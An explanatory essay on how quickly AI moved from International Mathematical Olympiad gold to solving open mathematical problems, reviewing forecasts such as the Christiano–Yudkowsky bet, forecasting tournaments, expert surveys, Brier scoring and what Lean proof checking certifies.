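# From olympiad gold to open problems: how quickly AI mathematics advanced and what forecasters expected

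## Olympiad problems, open problems and how forecasts are scored

In July 2025 artificial intelligence (AI) systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Over the next year AI systems settled several well-known problems that had been open for decades, and in November 2026 an AI-written proof established the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Forecasters had been estimating dates and probabilities for both olympiad results and solutions to open problems since 2021. How accurate they were depends partly on what each forecast counted as a gold medal, an open problem and a solution by AI.

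### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, and seven countries took part. In 2025, 630 contestants from 110 countries competed, according to the IMO's *Results*. Each country sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They work alone on two papers, which they sit on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants may bring rulers and compasses but no books or calculators. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory, and the third problem of each day is normally the hardest.

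Every answer must be a full proof. Markers give each answer a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score on the six problems is 42. According to the IMO, only a few contestants achieve this each year, and sometimes none do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explained in a preview of the 2025 contest that a correct final number without a proof earns at most one point.

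Under the IMO's *Regulations*, about half of the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about the top twelfth win gold. The jury, which consists of the team leaders, chooses the cutoffs after the marking, without a fixed formula. Joseph Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, tested a range of formulas against the jury's decisions since 1986 and found none that reproduced them all.

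Between 2016 and 2025, the gold cutoff ranged from 24 to 35 points. The 2025 cutoff was 35, equivalent to five complete solutions, and 72 contestants reached it. In 2026 the cutoff was 29. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that one member of the British team won gold with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem, a score that would have earned silver in 2025. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for machines because the cutoff depends only on how the human contestants score, and people and AI systems do not find the same problems hard.

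Every olympiad problem has a known solution before the contest. A country that proposes a problem must submit a solution with it, and the organisers then look for others. Their 2024 marking guide contained seven solutions to the sixth problem, which almost no contestant solved. A contestant can therefore assume that a proof exists, that school mathematics is enough to find it, and that it can be done in part of a morning. An approach that runs to twenty pages is almost certainly the wrong one. Even so, Epoch AI judged the third problem of each day to be sometimes very difficult even for professionals, and the first to be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate.

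### Open problems

An open problem is a mathematical question with no known answer in the literature when work on it begins. Someone working on it does not know whether the conjectured statement is true, how long a proof would be or which branch of mathematics would supply the methods. A proof or disproof may not even exist. For example, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics.

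In *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, published in Scientific American a month after the 2025 contest, Johns Hopkins mathematician Emily Riehl wrote that a research problem can take nine years, while the olympiad takes nine hours. She also quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and was of no use to the research mathematicians there. People often drew this contrast long before AI entered the contest. Evan Chen, who writes about mathematical olympiads, said in *against the research vs olympiads mantra* (2016) that it was true but that he wished people would stop saying it.

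Open problems vary widely in difficulty, however. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a faster method for finding the minimum of a function, and for 42 years nobody could prove that it always settles on the right value. Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, proved a simplified version in October 2025 after about 12 hours of work with the chatbot ChatGPT, and the full statement a few days later. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Ryu on the problem's importance. He estimated that ten acquaintances would very much appreciate a solution. The Riemann hypothesis was also open, and generations of mathematicians had worked on it. A forecast that "AI will solve an open problem" covers both problems, and the easier ones get solved first.

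### What the AI contributed

People still take part in most of these results, but to very different degrees. In an autonomous result, an AI produced the central argument or object without mathematical guidance from people, though people may have chosen the problem and checked the answer. In a co-developed result, people and an AI each supplied some of the central idea, and neither clearly led. In an AI-assisted result, people led the work and an AI supplied a named, necessary part.

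Ryu's proof is AI-assisted. ChatGPT kept producing false proofs that contained some sound steps. Ryu picked out those steps, fed them back with a new prompt and repeated the process. Quanta Magazine also describes a project by Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues that is better called co-developed. They wanted to know how quickly certain spaces of polynomial maps come to resemble the corresponding spaces of continuous maps. A system built on Google's Gemini model proved a simple case, and its proof revealed a structure that the three had not seen. They used it to sketch a general argument, and the system filled in the details. Vakil asked whether the idea was due to the mathematicians or the model.

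An AI's autonomy is also separate from the importance of its results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out six levels of autonomy based on how much people intervene, from an ordinary calculating tool at level 0 to a system at level 5 that identifies important problems and creates its own concepts and methods. An AI that proves a conjecture someone gave it is far from level 5, even if the conjecture is famous.

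### Why "AI can do research mathematics" has no single date

Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, wrote the claim as a template: at some point soon, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality. Each "some" is a blank, and until a speaker fills in the cost, supervision, field, success rate and quality, the claim is not definitely true or false, so it has no date on which it became true.

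Tao's own example is First Proof, a project for which mathematicians contribute research-level problems that they have solved but never posted online. Four AI systems, all using models that were public by 28 May 2026, attempted the second batch of ten problems, which came from a wide range of fields. Expert referees passed a solution if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Because this result combines the successes of four systems, any single system may have solved fewer than seven. The contributors also already had the answers, which places these problems somewhere between olympiad problems and open problems.

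The date when AI began doing research mathematics depends on what counts as a result and how much human help is allowed. If a small improvement on a best known value is enough, with experts writing the prompts, AI was doing research mathematics before it won olympiad gold. By late May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had made such improvements on 23 of the 67 problems its users had tried. If the AI must make a discovery on its own, the date is much later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) stated in April 2026 that no generally accepted case yet existed, apart from computer searches through a predefined space. Quanta Magazine announced the arrival of the "AI revolution in math" that same month. The two claims are compatible because they rest on different criteria.

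Most announcements omit the success rate. Tao points out that developers publish successes and not failures, and often withhold the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human help. A list of solved problems therefore doesn't show how likely the same system is to solve the next one.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Correctness, at least, can be checked by computer. Lean is a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Someone first translates the theorem's statement into Lean. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it.

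A kernel's acceptance of a proof can mislead in two ways: the kernel might have a bug, or the formal statement might not express what people think it does. Eryk Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, separates both problems from the question of whether the statement follows from the axioms.

Additional software can deal with bugs in proof checkers. Joachim Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. The standard precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, on the reasoning that these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

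People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists common translation errors, such as dropping a hypothesis or using natural numbers in place of integers. The second error is more serious than it looks because 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. A translator can also write contradictory assumptions, in which case the theorem applies to nothing and has a trivial but valid proof.

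A simpler failure is to prove a different theorem from the one claimed. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for readers of such claims, examined a large collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. One paper presents a purported proof of a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper, so the code does not certify the conjecture, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

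When the statement is right, formal checking saves a great deal of labour. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, but its statement takes up only a few lines of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had already vetted them. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers copied that statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the long proof established exactly that. Nobody had to understand the argument first. The kernel's acceptance does not show whether anyone understands the proof, who found it, or how much help the AI had.

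### Forecasts and their scores

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. By Quanta Magazine's count, the status of 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or about five and a half a month. A forecaster in September 2025 might have started from that figure, but would have needed to treat it with caution because mathematicians had solved some of these problems years before the site recorded the solutions. A forecaster who uses a base rate also assumes that whatever produced the past events will continue at the same pace.

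Trend extrapolation does not make that assumption. The forecaster fits a line or curve to a series of measurements, such as the scores of successive AI systems on a test, and extends it to predict later values. This allows for acceleration, but it needs a scale that includes the event being forecast. The olympiad scale stops at 42 points, and no score on it corresponds to solving an open problem.

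Either method yields a probability for an event. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event happened, and they can matter as much as the probability. After the 2025 contest, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the AI companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped. On that evidence, a forecasting question could resolve as yes if its criteria required only five correct solutions, but not if they required the IMO to certify that the work was unaided.

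The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was once the question has resolved. For a forecast probability *p* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. If one forecaster gave an event a 2% chance, another gave it 20%, and it happened, the first scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 and the second scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that an uninformed forecast of 50% would have received.

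| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Raising a forecast from 2% to 20% worsens the score by about 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and improves it by 0.32 if it does, so the change improves the expected score whenever the true chance is above 11%. More generally, if the true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest belief.

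One event is still weak evidence about a forecaster. If the same two people had given 2% and 20% to each of ten unrelated events and one had happened, their average scores would be 0.096 and 0.100, with the 2% forecaster slightly ahead. If two had happened, the averages would be 0.192 and 0.160, with the 20% forecaster ahead.

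## 2021 to 2023: the first forecasts of olympiad gold

On 8 March 2021, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, opened an early question on olympiad gold, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). Users forecast the date of the first win, and an AI counted only if its developers had released it as open source before the contest began. In November 2021 the median forecast was 2039, and users put the chance of a win by 2025 at about 8%.

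### The argument about takeoff speeds

That 8% soon came up in an argument between Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest economic effects to abilities far beyond human ones. Christiano had predicted a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. He reasoned that an incredibly intelligent AI would be preceded by a slightly worse one that could already transform the economy.

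In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered that a precursor can contain most of a later technology but have almost none of its effect. His example was chimpanzees, which share nearly all of the human brain's design but have built nothing close to a civilisation. He accepted that some measurements of AI would follow smooth curves, but doubted that anyone could use them to predict when a striking new ability would appear.

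Most of this concerned the distant future, so the two looked for a nearer-term question on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky suggested theorem proving. He thought the field might be one good idea away from a leap, and said he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 and olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano planned to forecast by extending roughly straight lines through results such as those of GPT-f, an early OpenAI theorem prover. He thought gold was well over five years away. His median guess, made with almost no thought, was that in five years automated systems would solve a tenth of the problems shortlisted for the IMO, excluding geometry and one easily automated kind of inequality.

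He first put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. After a little more thought he raised this to perhaps 2%, and put the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. He said these numbers did not really come from a trend line, since nobody can extend so short a trend so far.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano how much warning he expected. He argued that people who say something will not happen for five or ten years are usually right, but often keep saying it until two years before it happens. Christiano replied that it depended on how long and robust the trend was. He thought four years was a short horizon for theorem proving because the field had received little investment and spending could still rise by several orders of magnitude.

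When a reader told Yudkowsky that Metaculus users gave a probability of 8%, he doubled it and said that his own was "at least 16%". He added that he would have to look into the matter before saying how much higher.

Christiano went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and asked whether a very impressive automated prover could have won gold at each. He judged gold possible at two, tough but possible at four, and unlikely at four. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold, so in a lucky year an AI could skip the two problems that suited it least. Four contests remained before the end of 2025, and an AI needed only one such year. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the contest's most difficult problem.

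### The terms of the bet

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school competitions and two from the IMO. Christiano responded by setting out both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16% that an AI built before the contest would win IMO gold under contest time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. For his 4% forecast on the hardest problem, he counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3. The bet did not cover silver or bronze, which he gave perhaps a 20% chance.

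Yudkowsky and Christiano had not quite agreed on a deadline. Yudkowsky had committed to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and had suggested testing it on past IMO problems that the AI had not seen in training. Christiano's version required an AI that existed before the July contest. A system finished in October 2025 could therefore have met Yudkowsky's terms but not Christiano's. They did agree that the AI need not be open source, a requirement Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle".

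Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. After an email exchange, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%, against his own 8%, and scored the bet in bits, a logarithmic measure of evidence. If the event happened, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, because he had given it twice the probability. If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that someone who trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if he won. Readers objected that this was far too strong for a question each man had spent at most a few hours on, and Christiano moved the passage to a footnote.

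Several readers thought 8% was too low. One gave 30%, suspecting that olympiad problems would prove easier than most people thought. Another, an IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, had worked out how a specialised program might win gold. He thought standard algebra software could probably solve most geometry problems already, and he gave more than even odds that an AI could handle the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. Gold would then depend on one or two medium problems in algebra or number theory. He pointed out that such a program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest one. He thought Christiano's two probabilities were much too close together.

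Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would raise his probability of a "hard" takeoff, the abrupt kind that Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to 50%. He would also take a loss as evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. He did not think a loss would be much evidence about trend extrapolation as a method, "since we have ~no trend to extrapolate".

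Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level, and Christiano confirmed the result. The difference over the deadline did not matter because the systems existed before the contest. Christiano's 8% forecast had a Brier score of 0.846 and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast had a score of 0.706 (lower is better).

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did better. The 2025 systems solved the first five problems but failed on the sixth, which was combinatorics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

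### Early markets and the $500 bet

One of Christiano's readers set up the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, where people bet play money, to follow the wager. The price was far above either man's number from the start. Another reader reported betting it down from 58% to 40%, which he considered a bargain, but complained that his stake would be tied up for years. That delay is a reason to be wary of the early prices, because traders have little incentive to correct a price they think is wrong when a bet takes almost four years to pay out. The market was still at 45% at one point after OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024. It jumped to 93% when OpenAI announced its gold-level score.

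The median date forecast on Metaculus moved in mid-2022 from about ten years away to about seven. By early 2025 it was 7 April 2026, with the middle half of the distribution running from February 2025 to March 2028. The wins of July 2025 did not meet the question's open-source condition, so the question stayed open, and the estimate afterwards was 15 August 2026.

The same condition makes the original 8% hard to interpret. Matthew Barnett, who wrote many AI questions for the site, guessed in 2021 that most forecasters had not noticed it. If he was right, they were giving any AI roughly an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Forecasters who had noticed the condition must have put that chance higher.

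In 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong bet $500 against Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. Their conditions were similar to those on Metaculus but allowed closed-source systems, and they agreed that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would settle any dispute. The user thought that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental, and he wanted those who disagreed to commit themselves in advance. After an AI reached silver-medal level in July 2024, he thought he would very likely win, and the 2025 result met the bet's conditions.

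In the discussion of this bet, Christiano, who had given gold only an 8% chance, accepted that research was harder than the olympiad but did not think it was very far away. He estimated that the hardest research problems take people about a hundred to a thousand times longer than olympiad problems. He would be surprised if a thousand to ten thousand times more computing power, with suitable training data, were not enough to take AI from olympiad gold to transformative research and development.

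### The MATH forecasting contest

Because an AI either wins olympiad gold or does not, forecasters went years without a score to check their predictions against, until benchmarks provided one. The MATH benchmark consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, each requiring a short final answer but no proof. Computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's group at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2021, when the best AI got 6.9% right.

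That August, Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score on MATH and three other benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For MATH they expected 12.7% in 2022, then 21%, 31% and 52%. Steinhardt thought the forecasts rose too fast. He wrote that he would be pretty impressed by a system that got more than half the problems right, and that the forecast of 52% for 2025 "still just seems wild to me".

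Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on the MATH dataset in 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. A year later the best score was 69.6%. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

The 2022 miss was partly due to timing. Google released Minerva on 30 June, the day the forecast resolved. If Google had released it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. Their 2023 forecast would still have missed by a wide margin.

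Two other factors may have made the forecasts less accurate. The prize money came to about $80 per participant for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no such limits. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

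The second round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the outcomes. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had been a little too optimistic. The result on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, fell at the 66th percentile. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again did badly on MMLU, where the result was far above the range they had thought plausible.

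*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters (people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) systematically underestimated progress. The experts did so only in the first round, and Steinhardt knew their first-round views mainly from informal conversations. When he and others later had to write down probabilities, already knowing Minerva's score, they did reasonably well.

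### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest early set of forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that these discussions changed neither group's views much.

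By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

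| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts gave gold a probability of 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%. The superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to defend, because they had better evidence of fast progress in mathematics than Christiano did. He wrote before Minerva, and most of the tournament took place after it.

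The superforecasters may have been slow to take that evidence into account. At the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, only a few points above what Minerva achieved at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thought some of them might have run out of time, and that the experts might have looked better only because they had heard of Minerva. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts at the final stage, but the table shows they were still too low.

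The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat either rule over the 38 questions. The median of their forecasts did better than the individuals. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This comparison covers all 38 questions, and the four in the table are only about a tenth of them, so it doesn't show that extending past trends in a straight line would have predicted AI progress better than the experts did. Other questions concerned nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts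 no change is right about a nuclear attack in every year without one, but it would have predicted that the MATH score would stay at its 2022 level and that AI had no chance of winning olympiad gold.

Trend extrapolation is also hard to apply to these AI questions. Before Minerva, the record score on MATH was almost flat. Just after Minerva, a straight line through the last two points would have passed 100% before 2024. Forecasters of olympiad gold had no series of scores to extend.

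### Unlucky or miscalibrated?

A defender of the forecasters can say that unlikely things happen, and Christiano's loss on its own is entirely compatible with good calibration.

The XPT allows a stronger test because it has four misses in the same direction. Suppose the superforecasters' probabilities were correct, each was the chance of progress at least as fast as what followed, and the four outcomes were independent. The chance of all four occurring would then be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. The same calculation for the domain experts gives about 1 in 500. Under these assumptions, bad luck would not be a serious explanation for the misses.

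But the outcomes were not independent. Better language models raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and the same improvements helped with the olympiad. At the other extreme, if gold were possible only when the three benchmark results had also occurred, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The actual probability is between these extremes, but four questions are too few to show where. Bad luck remains a possible explanation for the experts' results, but it is a strained one for the superforecasters' even under the most generous assumption.

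Results outside language models fit the idea of one shared surprise. In Steinhardt's first round, a video-recognition score was slightly above its forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), and a score for resistance to deliberately misleading images was below its forecast (66.6% against 70.4%). The XPT participants expected the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to grow far faster than it did, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median forecasts for 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes a year from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts, against an actual 0.01 million. Domain experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and carbon capture, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Their better AI scores are therefore not clear evidence of better judgement.

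Calibration can also improve with feedback, as it did for Steinhardt between the first and second rounds. Forecasters of olympiad gold had much less feedback to learn from, because no AI had a published score on a full IMO until July 2024, a year before the first gold.

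## What was expected of open problems before mid-2025

Most early forecasts of olympiad gold gave no date for later success in research, so they don't show how long forecasters expected the interval to be. The fullest record of forecasts for both contests and research comes from surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. All three surveys covered a university mathematics contest and publishable theorems, and the 2023 survey also covered famous unsolved problems.

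### Three surveys of AI researchers

The contest was the Putnam competition, a yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Respondents estimated when AI would do as well as the best human entrants, a higher standard than IMO gold, which about a twelfth of contestants win. The research task was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems. The task added in 2023 was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solve one "without more input from humans". The examples included the seven Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered one million dollars for each in 2000.

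Respondents estimated when a task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If a lab solves a famous problem in November 2026, the task may have been feasible in this sense since late 2025.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that was sent to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and answered by 352. Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks, so 45 people answered the Putnam question and 31 answered the theorem question. Their combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding within 33.8 years on the Putnam and 43.4 years on theorems.

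AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of these questions and drew 738 responses. The blogger Scott Alexander listed the median answers from both years in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 2023 the team widened the survey to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, or about 250 for each task. Respondents expected publishable theorems in 22 years and the solution of a famous unsolved problem in 27, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The Putnam was not among the six tasks they expected to take more than ten years, so they expected it at least 12 years before publishable theorems and at least 17 years before a famous unsolved problem.

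| Survey and measure | Putnam | Publishable theorems | Famous unsolved problem | Gap after the Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, combined forecast | about 2050 | about 2060 | – | 9.6 years |
| 2016, median answer | 2051 | 2066 | – | 15 years |
| 2022, median answer | 2027 | 2037 | – | 10 years |
| 2023, combined forecast | 2033 or earlier | 2045 | 2050 | at least 12 and 17 years |

On every measure, AI researchers expected AI to take roughly a decade or more to get from the top of a student contest to research mathematics. Their contest forecasts held up much better than their research forecasts. Their 2022 median forecast for the Putnam was 2027, only two years after the first olympiad gold. That was more optimistic than Metaculus, whose users in mid-2022 thought olympiad gold was about seven years away.

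The research dates are harder to judge because none of the three surveys covered the kind of result that came first, an AI solving an ordinary open problem that someone else had posed. An AI can settle one of Erdős's questions without inventing the question or being able to solve such problems routinely. The Millennium Prize Problems are far harder than most open problems. A respondent could have expected AI to solve a first, minor open problem a year after matching the best Putnam entrants and still have given every date in the table. The gaps are therefore better read as upper limits on the time these researchers expected between the Putnam milestone and a first result.

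Alexander's list also makes the research task sound easier than it was. He shortened it to proving new theorems similar in difficulty to those in top journals, which leaves out "routinely" and the requirement to generate the theorems.

### Why the dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers' median forecast date for the Putnam moved 24 years earlier, and their date for publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier. These were the two largest shifts among the 32 tasks. The date for the typical task moved later by about three years.

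Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark may have contributed, but the survey had been open for 18 days when Google released the model, so some people answered without knowing of it. Researchers had also begun to revise their forecasts for language tasks before then. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a 2019 survey of a similar group, the expected date for an AI-written bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034.

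ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out over the following year, but the mathematics forecasts changed little further. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, compared the 2022 and 2023 answers and found no significant change for either the Putnam or publishable theorems. The test was weak, since the 95% interval for the change in the theorem forecast ran from about seven years earlier to seven years later. It did detect a shift of about 12 years in the forecast for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

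The combined 2023 forecast for that kind of AI was 2047, three years before the forecast for AI solving a famous unsolved problem. The two forecasts may be consistent, because human workers had not solved these problems either. A machine could do every human job better and still fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, the order shows how remote solving a Millennium Prize Problem seemed to most AI researchers less than two years before the first olympiad gold.

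### What the gap between two medians hides

Nobody in these surveys directly forecast the interval between the Putnam and publishable theorems. Grace's team assigned tasks at random, so mostly different people dated the two milestones. Even when the same people date both, the difference between the medians can be far from the typical person's expected gap. Suppose three experts put the Putnam 5, 10 and 40 years away and publishable theorems 6, 35 and 42 years away. The medians are 10 and 35, which suggests a gap of 25 years, but the experts' own gaps are 1, 25 and 2 years, with a median of 2.

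Even one respondent who answers "never" can make a combined forecast later. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the combined forecast. In 2023 they entered "never" as 100 million years, which adds almost nothing to the average probability in this century. If a fifth of respondents had answered that way, the average among the rest would have had to reach 62.5% before the overall average reached 50%.

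The wording of the question mattered as well. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved. The other half estimated the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two methods should agree in principle, but in 2023 respondents asked the first way put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and those asked the second way put it 34 years away. If the mathematics answers were equally sensitive to wording, a gap of ten years could easily have been seven or fourteen.

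Many respondents probably had no worked-out view to report. The median answers Alexander lists are all round numbers: 35 and 50 years away in 2016, and 5 and 15 years away in 2022. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year, and he found some evidence for this. The 2022 respondents thought that an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027, although he and two other judges agreed that one had existed since 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, according to the judges, met five more milestones, which respondents had placed between four and ten years away.

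A median of five years therefore often meant "hard, but people are making progress", and 15 years meant "harder than that". If so, the ten-year gap of 2022 reflects the order in which respondents expected the milestones more than the time they expected between them. That order was correct for mathematics, where AI did succeed at contests first, but across the milestones in general Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the actual one.

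The same people could also change their answers considerably. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed respondents from 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Over about three years, the group's date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could be due to chance in a group this small.

Low response rates may have added bias. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15% response rate, despite a $50 reward. Researchers in industry, many of whom worked closer to the newest systems, were only 61% as likely to respond as the average. After AI Impacts summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that nobody could rule out serious bias at that rate. Another replied that low response does less damage to comparisons between questions, such as which tasks researchers expect sooner. This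 is a fair defence of the gaps between questions in the table, and would fail only if non-respondents had an unusual view of research mathematics in particular, not just of AI in general.

### Base rates for solving famous problems

A forecaster who distrusted the surveys could have started from how often mathematicians solve such problems. In the 25 years to mid-2025, they solved one Millennium Prize Problem, the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003.

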